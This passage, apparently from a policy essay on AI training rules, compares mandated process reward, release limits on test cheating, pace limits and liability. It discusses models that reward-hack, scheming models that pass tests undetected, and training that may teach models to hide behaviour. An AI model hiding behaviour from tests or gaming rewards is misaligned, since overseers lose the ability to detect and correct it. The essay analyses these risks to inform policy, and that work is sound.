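| Method | No reward from results on long agent tasks | Reward code, graders, training data and complete logs | Train the overseer on results |
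| Results | No release if a model cheats in more than 1% of tests | Behaviour of checkpoints and finished models | Train until the tests look clean |
| Pace | No base model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 | Score on a shared text | Make more progress after pretraining |

**Method.** A rule requiring process reward is the only one of these that directly changes the reward regime, but it assumes that process reward works. Under the rule, each of the five developers loses 1 unit. Each avoids losing 3.31 units if r is 0.4 and 2.31 if r is 0.55, but only 0.66 at the doubtful guess of 0.85, which leaves all five worse off. The rule breaks even when r is about 0.78, and no experiment has yet shown that r for scheming is below 1. Legislators who wrote MONA into law today could be requiring a method that gives little protection, and developers would have less reason to look for a better one.

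An expiry date would limit the damage, since legislators would have to look at new evidence before renewing the rule. But a rule that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken when a company lobbies against it. Another option is a narrower rule that covers only some tasks. On slow or vaguely measured tasks, process reward may improve capability, so developers that believed this would comply without a penalty, and the norm would mainly spread information. On well-tested coding tasks, developers would lose the most by complying, so they would have the strongest incentive to cheat.

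Some rules about training methods are easier to check than others and depend less on disputed theory. For example, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. An inspector can test a network connection far more easily than establish what an overseer learned from. A rule against live access doesn't change what the reward encourages, but it limits what a badly rewarded agent can do during training.

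A rule on results leaves developers free to choose outcome reward, process reward or a mixture, which is an advantage while r is unknown. Such a rule works reasonably well for reward hacking, which tests can reveal, but not for scheming, because a schemer would pass the tests. Strict limits also give developers a reason to train against whatever the tests measure, which may teach models to hide the behaviour.

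Punishing developers after the harm has a different weakness, which is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example the company is worth 50 units, while the loss to everyone is about 27,000. No court could collect the difference, and after a permanent loss of human control there might be no courts. Liability is better suited to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which did damage that someone could assess and repair.

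A limit on capability could reduce the competitive disadvantage of process reward, even if the limit doesn't require developers to use it. Suppose developers training on outcomes need twelve months to reach an agreed limit, and process reward slows progress by 10%. A developer using process reward arrives after about 13.3 months. If everyone has to wait at the limit for at least six weeks, that developer catches up before anyone moves on. It loses some revenue but keeps its competitive position.

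This works only if the limit applies to finished agents, and a perplexity limit doesn't. Stein-Perlman prefers a different pace rule, a cap on computing power, partly because limits on individual models would let developers keep accumulating better algorithms, which a rival could steal. But a cap would give developers more reason to use whichever reward gets the most capability out of their computing power, which on well-tested tasks is probably outcome reward. His second choice, a compulsory delay before deployment, wouldn't favour either reward but would give assessors more time to examine the training run before anyone relied on the model.
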